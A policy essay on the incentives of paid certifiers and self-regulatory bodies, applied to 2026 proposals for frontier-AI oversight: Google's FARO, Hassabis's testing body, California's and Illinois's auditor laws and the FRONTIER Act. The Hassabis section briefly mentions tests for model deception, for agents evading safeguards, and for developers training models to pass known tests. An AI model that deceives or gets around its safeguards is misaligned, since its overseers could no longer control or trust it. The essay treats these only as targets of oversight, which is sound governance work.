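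In *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (2007), DeMarzo and colleagues found another problem with SROs. Customers can discipline agents themselves by taking their business away after a bad result. This penalty is crude because it also falls on honest agents who were unlucky, whereas an investigation penalizes only agents who have committed fraud. But an SRO's investigations can replace the customers' penalties and leave customers worse off than if there were no SRO.

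### Choosing who certifies

Economists call auditor shopping "forum shopping" when a company chooses among standard-setters, and "ratings shopping" when an issuer chooses among rating agencies.

In *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, Lerner and Tirole (2006) start with a technology owner who wants others to adopt the technology. A tough certifier is less likely to approve it, but its approval is more persuasive. The owner therefore wants the friendliest certifier that users will still believe.

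Suppose, to simplify, that users adopt a technology only if they think there is at least a 60 percent chance that it is good, and that every certifier passes all good technologies but some pass more bad ones than others. If users start by thinking the chance is 50 percent, approval from a certifier that passes two thirds of bad technologies is just enough to convince them. If they start at 30 percent, the owner needs a certifier that passes no more than about 29 percent of bad ones. Owners of more attractive technologies can therefore use more lenient certifiers and make fewer concessions to users. *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2007) later found some support for this pattern.

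In Lerner and Tirole's model, users know how friendly each certifier is and discount its approval accordingly. This limits how lenient a certifier can be, so the model alone doesn't prove a race to the bottom. Lerner and Tirole also find cases in which regulation cannot improve on the owner's choice, or in which partial regulation makes things worse. But the limit on leniency depends entirely on users' scepticism. If a law treats every recognized certificate as equally good, a firm that only wants to satisfy the law has no reason to choose anyone but the friendliest certifier.

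Users also need to know about failed applications. According to *Fear of Rejection* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013), certifiers may keep the names of rejected applicants secret, partly because applicants want to avoid the stigma. A company that fails with a demanding certifier can then go to an easier one, and the public sees only the certificate it finally gets.

Hidden rejections can mislead people even when every certifier is honest. Suppose half of all investments are good, and two rating agencies each judge correctly 80 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently. A bad investment has a 20 percent chance of a good rating from one agency, but a 36 percent chance of at least one good rating from the two. If the agencies disagree, the issuer publishes only the good rating. An investor who takes that rating at face value thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the investment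 is good, but the chance is 50 percent because the two ratings cancel out.

For this reason, Bolton and colleagues find that two agencies often serve the market worse than one, although two ratings could in principle give investors more information. The effect of competition on outright lying is less clear. A second good rating adds less to an investment's price than the first, so each of two competing agencies charges less and gains less from inflating its ratings. But each also expects lower future profits, so it has less to lose if investors catch it.

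Bolton and colleagues propose that issuers pay rating agencies before seeing the rating, so that an agency gains nothing by inflating it. Issuers could still hide ratings they dislike, so agencies would also have to publish every rating they produce. An agency that gets the same fee whatever rating it gives may stop working hard to be accurate, so the remedy also includes supervision of its methods.

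Jacopo Bizzotto takes a more favourable view of competition. In his model, it can encourage issuers to put in more effort than a monopoly would, provided that agencies willing to sell a good rating do not care much about their reputations. However, issuers in his model hire every available agency rather than leaving out the strict ones. This suggests that the number of certifiers matters less than whether the client can discard a bad result.

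### Borrowing a good name

A voluntary industry body can also become weak because of who joins it. According to a commentary from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, the usual idea of self-regulation is that firms join such a body to signal to customers that they meet its high standards. If outsiders can't tell good members from bad ones, the signal is most useful to firms with something to hide, which leads to what economists call adverse selection.

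Suppose six careful companies form a safety association. While all its members are safe, customers' trust is worth $3 million a year to each. Dues are $500,000 and following the safety code costs another $500,000, so each company gains $2 million. Then fourteen careless companies join, pay their dues and ignore the code. Customers learn that only 30 percent of members are safe, and the value of membership falls to $900,000. The careful companies are still paying $1 million, so they leave. The careless companies pay only dues and would have stayed at that value, but with no safe members left, membership is soon worth nothing.

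An association can prevent this by inspecting its members and expelling those that ignore the code. In the example, that would mean giving up $7 million of its $10 million in annual dues. The more members an association needs to expel, the less it can afford to do so. Publishing each member's results would also solve the problem, because careless companies could no longer share the reputation of careful ones.

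Compulsory membership avoids adverse selection because firms cannot choose whether to join. It also means that membership is no sign of a firm's quality. The adverse selection argument therefore applies mainly to voluntary schemes, such as the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, and hardly at all to bodies like FINRA.

### Will concern for reputation keep certifiers honest?

Defenders of industry funding reply that credibility is all an auditor has to sell, and that no sensible firm would risk it for one client. The $20 million cost of discovery in the auditor's calculation already includes lost credibility, so the disagreement is about whether that cost is large enough and how likely discovery is.

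*Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) examines the argument, made by rating agencies after the subprime mortgage crisis, that concern for their reputation keeps them honest. In its model, this works only if an agency gets a large enough share of its income from sources other than rating complex products. If complex products become a major source of income, there is always some chance that the agency is too lax, and once its reputation is good enough, it is certain to inflate ratings. An agency can build trust with accurate ratings and then exploit it by inflating later ones, so a long record of honesty does little to guarantee that the next rating is honest.

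Applied to auditing, this supports the comparison between an auditor with six clients and one with 600, but Mathis and colleagues look at the share of income from one kind of work, not from one client. An auditor with 600 clients could still be at risk if all of them wanted the same difficult and profitable certificate.

Reputation also depends on someone eventually finding out whether the certifier was right. Mahmoud Elamin, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, compared two repeated games. If nobody can ever verify a rating, there is no equilibrium in which the agency reveals what it knows. If there is any chance of verification, a sufficiently patient agency will be honest. The second result is encouraging for supporters of private certification, but the agency must be more patient as verification becomes rarer. For example, if an auditor certifies that a plant will not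 suffer a once-in-a-century accident, probably no one can check the claim until after the auditor retires.

A certifier can also protect its reputation without being accurate. An economist who had studied rating agencies argued in a column for VoxEU, an economics website, that worrying about reputation is not the same as worrying about reliable ratings. For example, an auditor may find it safer to go along with general opinion than to report findings that contradict it, since few people will blame the auditor for a mistake that everyone made.

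Legislators might try to reinforce the effect of reputation by making certifiers liable for their mistakes. In the auditor's calculation, raising the cost of discovery from $20 million to $50 million would lower the threshold from 12.5% to 5%. But Xu, Stinchcombe and Whinston, in *Buying Truth in a Competitive Market*, find that greater liability for certifiers effectively reduces outsiders' trust when organizations need certification at almost any price. Making the certified organization liable for false statements works better, because it strongly deters such statements. The audited firm would then have less reason to look for a lenient auditor.

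### Shared disasters and inside knowledge

A better argument for industry associations is that an accident at one company can hurt the others. Customers may avoid the whole industry, and the government may impose harsh new rules on everyone. Suppose a disaster at any of ten companies would cost each of them $500 million. One company can save $20 million a year by skipping a precaution, but doing so raises the annual chance of a disaster by one percentage point. The company's own expected loss is only $5 million a year, so it skips the precaution. The expected loss to all ten is $50 million a year, so an association acting for all of them would require the precaution.

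Here the members want strict policing of one another. DeMarzo and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion because the brokers in their model all gain from weak policing and lose nothing when another broker cheats. Which description fits depends on whether the harm draws attention to the whole industry, as explosions do but small overcharges spread across thousands of customers usually do not.

Even an industry that fears scandal will spend on precautions only up to the value of its own losses. If the same precaution cost $100 million, the association would oppose it, although it might still be worthwhile once deaths and injuries were counted. Members who share a reputation also have a reason to keep problems quiet. Van Koten cites a 2007 model by Javier Núñez in which an SRO has incentives to cover up violations it has already detected. Fear of scandal can therefore lead an association to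 discipline its members strictly in private without disclosing their violations.

The remaining reply is that industry associations know more than outsiders, as Braithwaite argued of company inspectors. For this reason, van Koten assumes that an SRO can investigate more cheaply than a government. Kidd (2022) agrees that industry bodies have a less severe knowledge problem than government, but warns that pressure from interest groups may disrupt their work more.

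That choice can be close in Van Koten's figures. In the table above, customers get 7 from an unsupervised SRO that polices lightly and 6 from a government that does all the policing at four times the cost. If investments succeed half the time instead of a quarter of the time, brokers have more opportunities to cheat, and customers get 23 from the unsupervised SRO and 37 from the government. Better information can make up for weak incentives, but only if there isn't too much to gain from cheating.

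### When to expect strict or lax policing

Theory predicts that an auditor paid by its client will be strict if the client can't easily dismiss it, outsiders are likely to discover a false report fairly soon, and the auditor would lose most of its income if they did. It predicts lax work if a few clients supply most of the auditor's income and mistakes take years to emerge, and even laxer work if adverse results can be hidden or the law accepts every certificate on equal terms.

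Theory predicts that a self-regulatory organisation (SRO) with compulsory membership will police its members strictly if one member's failure visibly damages the rest, or if a government able to do the job itself can see what the SRO actually does and is willing to step in. If neither condition holds, theory predicts that the SRO will police less than the public would want, even if its staff are honest and most of its members obey the rules. A secure income does not solve this problem, because members can still vote to keep enforcement light.

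Voluntary associations have the hardest task. Their members must value the association's good name enough to pay for real inspections, and the association must be able to expel a company without losing money it depends on. That would be very difficult for an association of three large firms, even if each firm wanted the other two to be safe.

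## The proposal for one industry-funded standards body for frontier AI

Several AI industry leaders want a single standards body that the biggest developers would pay for. In June and July 2026, they proposed that a federal agency supervise it. By September, three companies were planning to start the body without a federal agency to supervise it.

The industry already has the Frontier Model Forum, which its members have funded since 2023. The Forum helps write guidance but does not inspect or punish anyone. Supporters of a new body want it to check whether developers follow such guidance. In some versions of the proposal, it could also keep a model off the market.

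### Google's frontier AI regulatory organization

Google's white paper *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. The industry would pay for it, and a federal agency would supervise it and could veto its rules. Google suggested the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department as the supervisor. The board would include both independent directors and industry representatives, but Google left the proportions open.

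A company would become a member once it had developed a frontier model, defined at first as one whose training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The FARO or a government standards institute would soon replace that threshold with a test of whether a model could meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The FARO would then set standards for building, testing and deploying these models, drawing on guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum and on national and international standards. Google hoped other governments would automatically accept models that the FARO had verified.

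Most of these standards do not exist yet, so Google wanted to begin with audits of procedure. Each developer would publish a safety framework setting out which risks would trigger which precautions, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it would respond to an incident. An auditor hired by the developer would check once a year whether it had followed its framework. Before releasing a materially new model, the developer would also attest to the FARO that it had followed its framework. Audits against common technical standards would come later.

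Braithwaite wanted an agency to approve each company's rules. Google lists what a framework must cover but makes no one responsible for rejecting a weak one, so a developer that promised little could easily pass its early audits.

Google also proposed three protections for the companies under audit. Auditors would work from a predefined set of documents, companies could plan corrections before an auditor finalized the report, and the report would go to the FARO in confidence. Some of this is reasonable, since a public report could expose a company's security weaknesses to thieves. But an auditor who sees only standard documents would miss much of what interviews and internal records could reveal, and secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to catch a lenient auditor. Google's president of global affairs, Walker (2026), described the audits as voluntary in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic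 approach to AI governance*.

The white paper's precedents include FINRA, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (which writes rules for the power grid), state bar associations, stock exchanges and the American Medical Association. Google described them all as industry-funded bodies that write and enforce binding rules under a government veto. This description fits FINRA and the grid body, but it fits the American Medical Association poorly, because doctors can practise without joining it and state boards issue their licences. Another precedent, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, is funded mainly by fees on listed companies and brokers rather than by the audit firms it inspects.

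### Hassabis's version

On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, published a personal proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He also took FINRA as his model for a standards body, with federal oversight and mostly industry funding. The main difference from the white paper is that this body would test the models themselves from the start.

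The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories on tests relevant to national security, including whether a model could help with cyberattacks or create biological threats. Other tests would check for signs of deception and for attempts by AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) to get around their safeguards. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter. It would consult the companies on them at first, but later write secret tests of its own, because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to pass without making it safer.

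In the first phase of Hassabis's proposal, developers would voluntarily share each model up to 30 days before release. Because 30 days is a maximum, a company that shared its model three days before launch would still comply. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) instead reported the period as at least 30 days, which would be a much stronger commitment.

Once the tests had proved effective and robust, companies could deploy a frontier model in the United States only if it passed them. Hassabis did not set a date or say who would decide that the tests were good enough. Kahn reported that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said he understood the pragmatic case for starting with a voluntary scheme but wanted a clear roadmap to a mandatory one. Bengio also wanted independent audits of whether companies met the body's standards.

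Hassabis's essay proposed a board that included independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, he envisaged a board with an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's top prize, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community. He wanted the body operating before the end of the year.

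He also suggested that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the risks became serious enough. This would give it power over the pace of the whole industry, which Google's white paper had not proposed.

### The Treasury plan and the stalled order

By July the government had its own reasons to want a more orderly system. In June it had imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable two models. Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure, according to Axios. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, initially released its next model only to partners the government had vetted.

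Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, as FINRA does. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing the plan but that President Trump had not yet seen it. It was unclear what tests the regulator would use, who would fund it, or what exactly the SEC would do.

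Unlike the industry's proposals, the Treasury plan would give financial firms as well as AI companies a larger part in setting safety standards. Banks are likely victims of AI-assisted cyberattacks, so they would have a reason to ask for strict tests of a model's hacking abilities, but less reason to care about risks that did not affect banking.

The choice of supervisor was more doubtful. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) preferred to build the supervisor around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. He accepted that the SEC had the most experience of overseeing SROs, but pointed out that it lacked the expertise and security arrangements to evaluate models for cyber or biological threats.

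The administration then circulated a draft executive order calling for an SRO for companies that make the most advanced models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. By late August the draft had stalled, and Stan reports that it had not won enough support inside the administration.

Officials had already fought over a different order in May. Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI* describes how the presidential adviser David Sacks persuaded Trump to scrap a plan for extended government review of AI models, to the surprise of Bessent and Wiles. In July, Sacks said a self-regulatory body would be better than direct government regulation, but by September he was warning of an AI cartel and urging each company to act on its own.

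Thomas argues that only Congress can fully establish a supervised SRO, so even a signed order would not have been enough. Compulsory membership and binding rules, on this argument, require a statute.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called on 12 September for coordination on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

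The body's tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Stan, it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. If the developers paid those auditors, the Authority would have to be strict with people its own members had hired. Withdrawing an auditor's certificate might also inconvenience every member using that auditor.

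Stan reports that nobody had set out the Authority's enforcement powers. The working group had considered several well-known people for chief executive, but Stan doesn't name an appointee or any member beyond the three founders. Much of this comes from anonymous sources, although OpenAI confirmed on the record that work on a standards body was under way.

Without a statute, the Authority's power over its members would come from a contract, in which they could agree to pay fines, let the Authority publish their breaches or accept expulsion. These penalties would not stop a company that had left or never joined from releasing a model. Hassabis's second phase, in which a model must pass before anyone can deploy it in the United States, would still need the government.

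In early December 2026, the Authority still appeared to be only a plan. One news aggregator reported a formal launch in early October, but no company announcement or major news report seems to support this. The White House met the three companies and other signatories of its voluntary AI accord on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they set deadlines for hiring auditors and introducing internal controls, but does not mention the Authority. The Authority's target date had not passed, so this omission is only weak evidence that the plan was in trouble.

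### Why supporters want a single body

The argument about expertise is partly about pay. Thomas estimates that hiring a very good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year, more than Congress lets agencies pay civil servants. A body with 200 such engineers would spend about $200 million a year on them before buying any computing power for tests. Google adds that a FARO's staff could hold security clearances, which they would need to examine some of the most dangerous capabilities.

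Thomas concedes that Congress could give an ordinary agency higher salaries, industry funding and quicker procedures. But he argues that Congress has never done so for a direct regulator, while it has repeatedly combined these features in SROs for finance, electricity and other industries. This is a good argument about what is politically likely in the United States, but it has little bearing on other countries.

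Supporters also expect a private body to change its rules faster than an agency would, which matters if tests need replacing every quarter. Thomas doubts that an SRO would update its rules quickly without pressure, because he thinks its best strategy would be to write one set of rules that satisfies the law and then stop. He would let the supervising agency request a rule by a deadline and impose its own if the SRO's response was inadequate. The Authority, as reported, would have no supervisor to do this.

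Industry funding spares taxpayers the cost and protects the budget from political changes in Congress. But the most independent form of industry funding is a levy, which needs the government to impose it. Thomas proposes a levy on the companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. If customers spent $400 billion a year on computing, for example, a 0.05 percent levy would raise $200 million. Three companies acting alone cannot impose such a levy on everyone else, so the Authority will probably depend on dues or donations.

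Predictability probably explains much of the executives' enthusiasm. Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed Hassabis's idea, OpenAI's Sam Altman called it "thoughtful", and Elon Musk considered it a good starting point. A developer that knows the tests and the timetable in advance can plan a release, which Anthropic could not do in June. But this benefit depends on the government agreeing to use the new system instead of improvising, since a company could otherwise pass all the Authority's tests and still face export controls the next day.

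A common set of tests would also ease the race among developers, because none of them could gain an advantage by testing less. This requires broad membership, but the founders of a voluntary body cannot make their rivals join.

### Rules written by a few incumbents

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected on CNBC that a small group of AI companies should not define the rules for everyone, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted binding international rules instead of voluntary industry standards (Le360, 2026). Some Republicans accused the large companies of trying to write regulations that would protect them from competitors.

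Critics worry that the incumbents will make the rules too easy for themselves and too expensive for their rivals. One rule can justify both worries. If a mandatory test cost $20 million per model and nearly every model passed, Google could easily afford it, a new company might struggle to pay, and the public would get very little extra safety.

Hassabis answers the second worry by exempting every model below the frontier, including most models from start-ups and universities. Thomas thinks participating would cost a frontier company little compared with the computing it needs anyway. He wants start-ups that develop new frontier models to be members so that they can vote on the rules.

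This reply depends on who decides where the frontier begins. A low threshold would burden smaller competitors, while a high one could leave out a dangerous model. Hassabis would let the standards body choose the benchmarks, which would give its funders some influence over who has to join. Thomas gives the decision to the government supervisor for this reason, although the SRO could advise.

He also proposes rules to keep incumbents from controlling the board. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. Members would jointly elect the industry governors, so no company would have a permanent seat. An independent candidate would need majority support from both the industry governors and the independents already serving. The supervisor could veto anyone chosen for the board.

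Double approval makes it hard for a political administration or a single company to pack the board, but it also lets the industry governors block any independent candidate they expect to be too strict. Nobody independent is on the board yet to approve the first independent governors. Thomas suggests that the statute should name them or create a selection committee with members from outside the industry. Without a statute, the founding companies would have to choose these governors or the people who select them.

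### Antitrust exposure without a statute

US antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies in an industry often set technical standards together without breaking this law, but the risk of a violation rises when an agreement limits what they sell or when they sell it.

Some of the Authority's work could therefore be done more safely than the rest. A common form for reporting incidents would barely affect competition. Requiring 30 days of testing before any model's release would be riskier because it would delay products that customers want. A coordinated slowdown would be riskier still, since its purpose would be to make competitors develop their products more slowly.

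Good intentions may not be a sufficient defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned competitive bidding, and rejected its argument that price competition would endanger public safety. A court might treat a safety test for AI models differently from a ban on bidding, but the companies cannot rely on that.

Amodei has said that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" before companies could discuss slowing down together, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI of agreeing to make their products worse and improve them more slowly.

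FINRA is better protected because federal law authorized it and, as the law professor Andrew Tuch told Le360, the SEC must approve its rules. An AI body without such approval would face more legal risk as it became stricter. If it expelled a developer or refused to certify an auditor, the excluded company could sue, claiming that its competitors had conspired against it. Cautious lawyers might advise the board to publish guidance rather than impose penalties.

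Thomas proposes a statute with an antitrust exception for safety coordination. He suggests that until Congress passes one, the president could exempt an early version of the SRO from antitrust law under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies. CAISI would approve the SRO's testing guidelines, and federal agencies could buy only from developers that followed them.

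The White House accord may offer weaker protection. Under it, the companies will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and the Center for AI Safety suggests that this could work as a waiver in practice. Federal officials would find it awkward to prosecute companies for meetings that the president had endorsed. But a voluntary accord does not exempt the companies from antitrust law, and customers and competitors can sue without the administration's approval.

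## Two rival designs for AI: licensed private auditors and a public agency

The main alternatives to an industry-run standards body are licensed private auditors and a public agency. In the first design, the government licenses private organizations to assess AI developers, and each developer hires one. In the second, government staff examine the models and can stop a release. American legislators have gone further with private auditors than with a public agency. In 2026 California created an official status for private auditors, and Illinois required the largest developers to hire an auditor every year.

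### Regulatory markets

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a system they call regulatory markets. They thought that legislators lacked the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, and that pure self-regulation would not hold companies to what the public wanted.

In the licensing design, the government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, and licenses private regulators that can show how they would achieve those outcomes. Every developer must buy oversight from a licensed regulator of its choice. The regulator writes the detailed rules and checks that its clients follow them. The government monitors the results and can withdraw the licence of a regulator whose clients miss the target.

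Suppose the government will accept no more than ten serious incidents a year among each regulator's clients. One regulator sends engineers to every client for six weeks, and another runs monitoring software at half the cost. If both stay within the limit, developers will move to the cheaper one and the public loses nothing. If the cheaper regulator's clients have thirty incidents, it loses its licence and all its clients.

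The best argument for this design is that it lets elected officials decide how much risk the public should accept and leaves the testing to private auditors. Officials are badly placed to decide how to test a model for hacking ability, since the best method may change within months. Andrew Freedman, who runs the advocacy group Fathom, argues that fixed rules won't work for a technology that moves faster than any law, and he prefers competing verifiers who answer for real-world results. Competing auditors may also use different methods, so a blind spot in one method would not affect every developer.

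The threat of losing a licence also makes leniency less attractive to the auditor. In the earlier example, an auditor with six clients lost $20 million if a false pass was exposed, so leniency was profitable if the chance of discovery was below 12.5%. If the auditor lost its licence on exposure, it would lose all six clients, worth $30 million, and the threshold would fall to about 8%. The improvement is modest because the auditor has so few clients to lose.

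### What California enacted

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. The first, SB 813, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to decide how an auditor can qualify as an independent verification organization (IVO) (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Applicants must describe their qualifications and the tests they plan to use. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, for example because of a conflict of interest or poor cybersecurity.

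No developer has to hire an IVO. The office of Senator McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a voluntary and flexible framework. An IVO may charge a reasonable market rate to the company it assesses, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

Early versions of the bill offered developers substantial legal protection for having their models certified. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes the March 2025 version as giving civil immunity for harms caused by a certified model. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) also lists a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, meaning a court would start by assuming that the developer of a certified model had been careful. Neither protection is in the signed law, under which an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

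Removing immunity probably made the system safer but less attractive to developers. Immunity could have been worth far more to them than the cost of an audit, so they would have had a strong reason to look for the most lenient IVO. Without immunity or a legal duty to hire an IVO, the first customers may be companies that are already careful and want to prove it.

Legislators also changed who writes the standards. The version of the bill before the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July hearing on *SB 813* (2026) would have created a state commission. According to CalMatters, the commission would have developed standards for assessing AI systems. The signed law instead directs the agency to consider existing standards and lets IVOs propose their own methods. The agency must also consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing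 AI companies.

The second law, AB 1405, regulates auditors whether or not they become IVOs. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from January 2029 nobody may sell an audit of compliance with California's AI laws without joining a state registry. Auditors must tell the state how they work and employ competent people, but registration is much weaker than a licence because the state does not test their competence before registering them.

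AB 1405 has more detailed conflict rules than SB 813:

- An auditor cannot have a financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable audit fee does not count as such a relationship by itself.
- An auditor cannot assess a system or process that it materially helped to design or run.
- Someone who worked for the developer on the matter under audit must wait 12 months before joining the audit.
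- Nobody may seek or accept a job with the developer while taking part in the audit.

Earlier versions also barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after the audit. Legislators dropped that rule, so an auditor can apply for a job with the developer within days of finishing a favourable report.

Members of the public can report misconduct to the agency, and auditors may not punish employees who do so. The agency can remove an offender from the registry after giving it a chance to correct the problem. But the auditor doesn't have to give its report to anyone except the developer. Without a complaint, the state may have little reason to look more closely at a lenient audit.

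### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois became the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier AI when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Later that month, DLA Piper (2026) knew of no other US AI law that required them, though Virginia had ordered a study of whether an IVO system would work.

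From January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires frontier-model developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Each developer must also hire an auditor every year to check its compliance.

The act, like Google's plan but unlike Braithwaite's model, doesn't require an official to approve the framework first. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, not whether its safeguards are good enough, so a developer with a vague framework could pass easily.

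The developer chooses its auditor, who needs demonstrated competence but no licence. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, so an auditor presumably could not own shares in the developer. The fee cannot depend on the audit's result, which removes the most direct pressure on the auditor, but the auditor could still be lenient in order to win next year's contract.

The public and the state will see only part of what the auditor finds. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to state officials. The attorney general can ask for the report, but the developer may redact that copy too. Redactions have to protect something specific, such as trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, and the developer must explain them as far as it safely can. The state will find it harder to notice a weak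 audit if it sees only redacted reports.

Morrison Foerster puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Such a company may care less about the penalty than about the embarrassment of a critical report. Illinois will accept equivalent federal rules in place of its own only if they include independent audits.

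### The FRONTIER Act

The federal FRONTIER Act is much closer to a regulatory market. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It was pending in a House committee in September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

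The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has two levels of audit. A large frontier developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would need an annual compliance audit like the one in Illinois. A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to hire a licensed IVO.

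The IVO would judge whether the developer's safeguards were adequate, including those for models the developer used only internally. It would report at least every six months to the developer and, at the same time, to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, so the developer could not negotiate the wording before the government saw it.

To get a licence, an IVO would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and had adequate methods. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if the IVO lost its independence, if technology made its methods obsolete, or if models it had verified did not achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". In the last case, the IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make.

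That exception gives an IVO a good reason to report problems, because it could lose the licence if it stays silent. It might also encourage an IVO to report every weakness it can imagine, so that it can point to the list after an accident.

Under the bill, safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $10 billion a year, and a disaster would cost $500 billion. If the annual chance of disaster is 1 percent, the expected loss is $5 billion a year and the model passes, but at 3 percent the expected loss rises to $15 billion and it fails.

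Suppose a lenient IVO estimates a 1 percent annual chance of disaster and a strict one estimates 3 percent. The chance of ten years without a disaster is about 90 percent if the lenient IVO is right and about 74 percent if the strict one is right. The government would therefore learn very little from a decade without a disaster about which IVO deserved to keep its licence. This is the most serious problem for regulatory markets in AI. They work best when harms are frequent enough to count, and the bill is about harms that may never have happened before.

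The Under Secretary could revoke a licence before any disaster if government experts thought an IVO's estimates were too low. But the government would then need people able to check the work of IVOs, which were appealing partly because they would supply expertise the government lacked.

Developers could also shop for an IVO. Few companies would qualify as very large, so each IVO might have only one or two of them as clients, and losing one could cost it half its income. Officials might hesitate to revoke an IVO's licence, because doing so could leave a developer without an IVO until another could take it on. The duty to hire an IVO would begin only a year after the government had licensed one able to do the work.

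The government could stop this kind of shopping by assigning each developer an IVO for a fixed term. But supporters want IVOs to compete for clients because they expect competition to produce better and cheaper methods. An IVO can win clients through better testing or through leniency, and if the government cannot measure outcomes, it cannot easily tell which.

### How much an auditor can know

A licence determines who may audit a developer, but not how much the auditor will see. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which would indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

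| Level | What the auditor can do | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess particular systems, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best current practice, and their proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | See more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risk across the company | Their near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Take fewer claims on trust and examine more of the company's systems and decisions | Not yet feasible |
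| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

They count a review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, among the first audits at AAL-1.

Auditors need more access to provide greater assurance. Besides reading records and interviewing staff, an auditor might examine a model's internal workings and the company's use of computing power. To protect secrets, only a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material, at the company's offices and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

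This access lets auditors find things that testing the public product would not reveal. For example, records of computing power might show that a company's chips did far more work than its declared projects needed, which could indicate an undisclosed training run. Auditors might also find that a version for business partners had weaker safeguards.

Illinois guarantees auditors the "materials" they reasonably need but does not mention staff or systems, so an auditor might have to work mainly from documents if a developer refused interviews. The FRONTIER Act would also give IVOs access to personnel and systems, and would require IVOs to report any material limit on what they could see.

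Brundage and colleagues would also have audit findings lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. They propose occasional deep reviews of slow-changing matters such as safety culture, reviews after major releases, and automated monitoring of systems that change daily.

To keep auditors independent, they recommend mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and cooling-off periods for people moving between audit firms and AI companies in either direction. AB 1405 sets a fixed period only for people coming from the developer. They also recommend standard terms of engagement that would require every auditor to ask for the same access, so that a developer could not choose one who asks for less.

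Under the proposal, an "auditor of auditors" would check whether auditors obey these rules. It would be a non-profit body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The government would approve its standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would review audits directly, so it could discover that an auditor was lenient before a disaster happened. This partly answers the measurement problem in regulatory markets, though the body would need some of the same scarce experts as the auditors.

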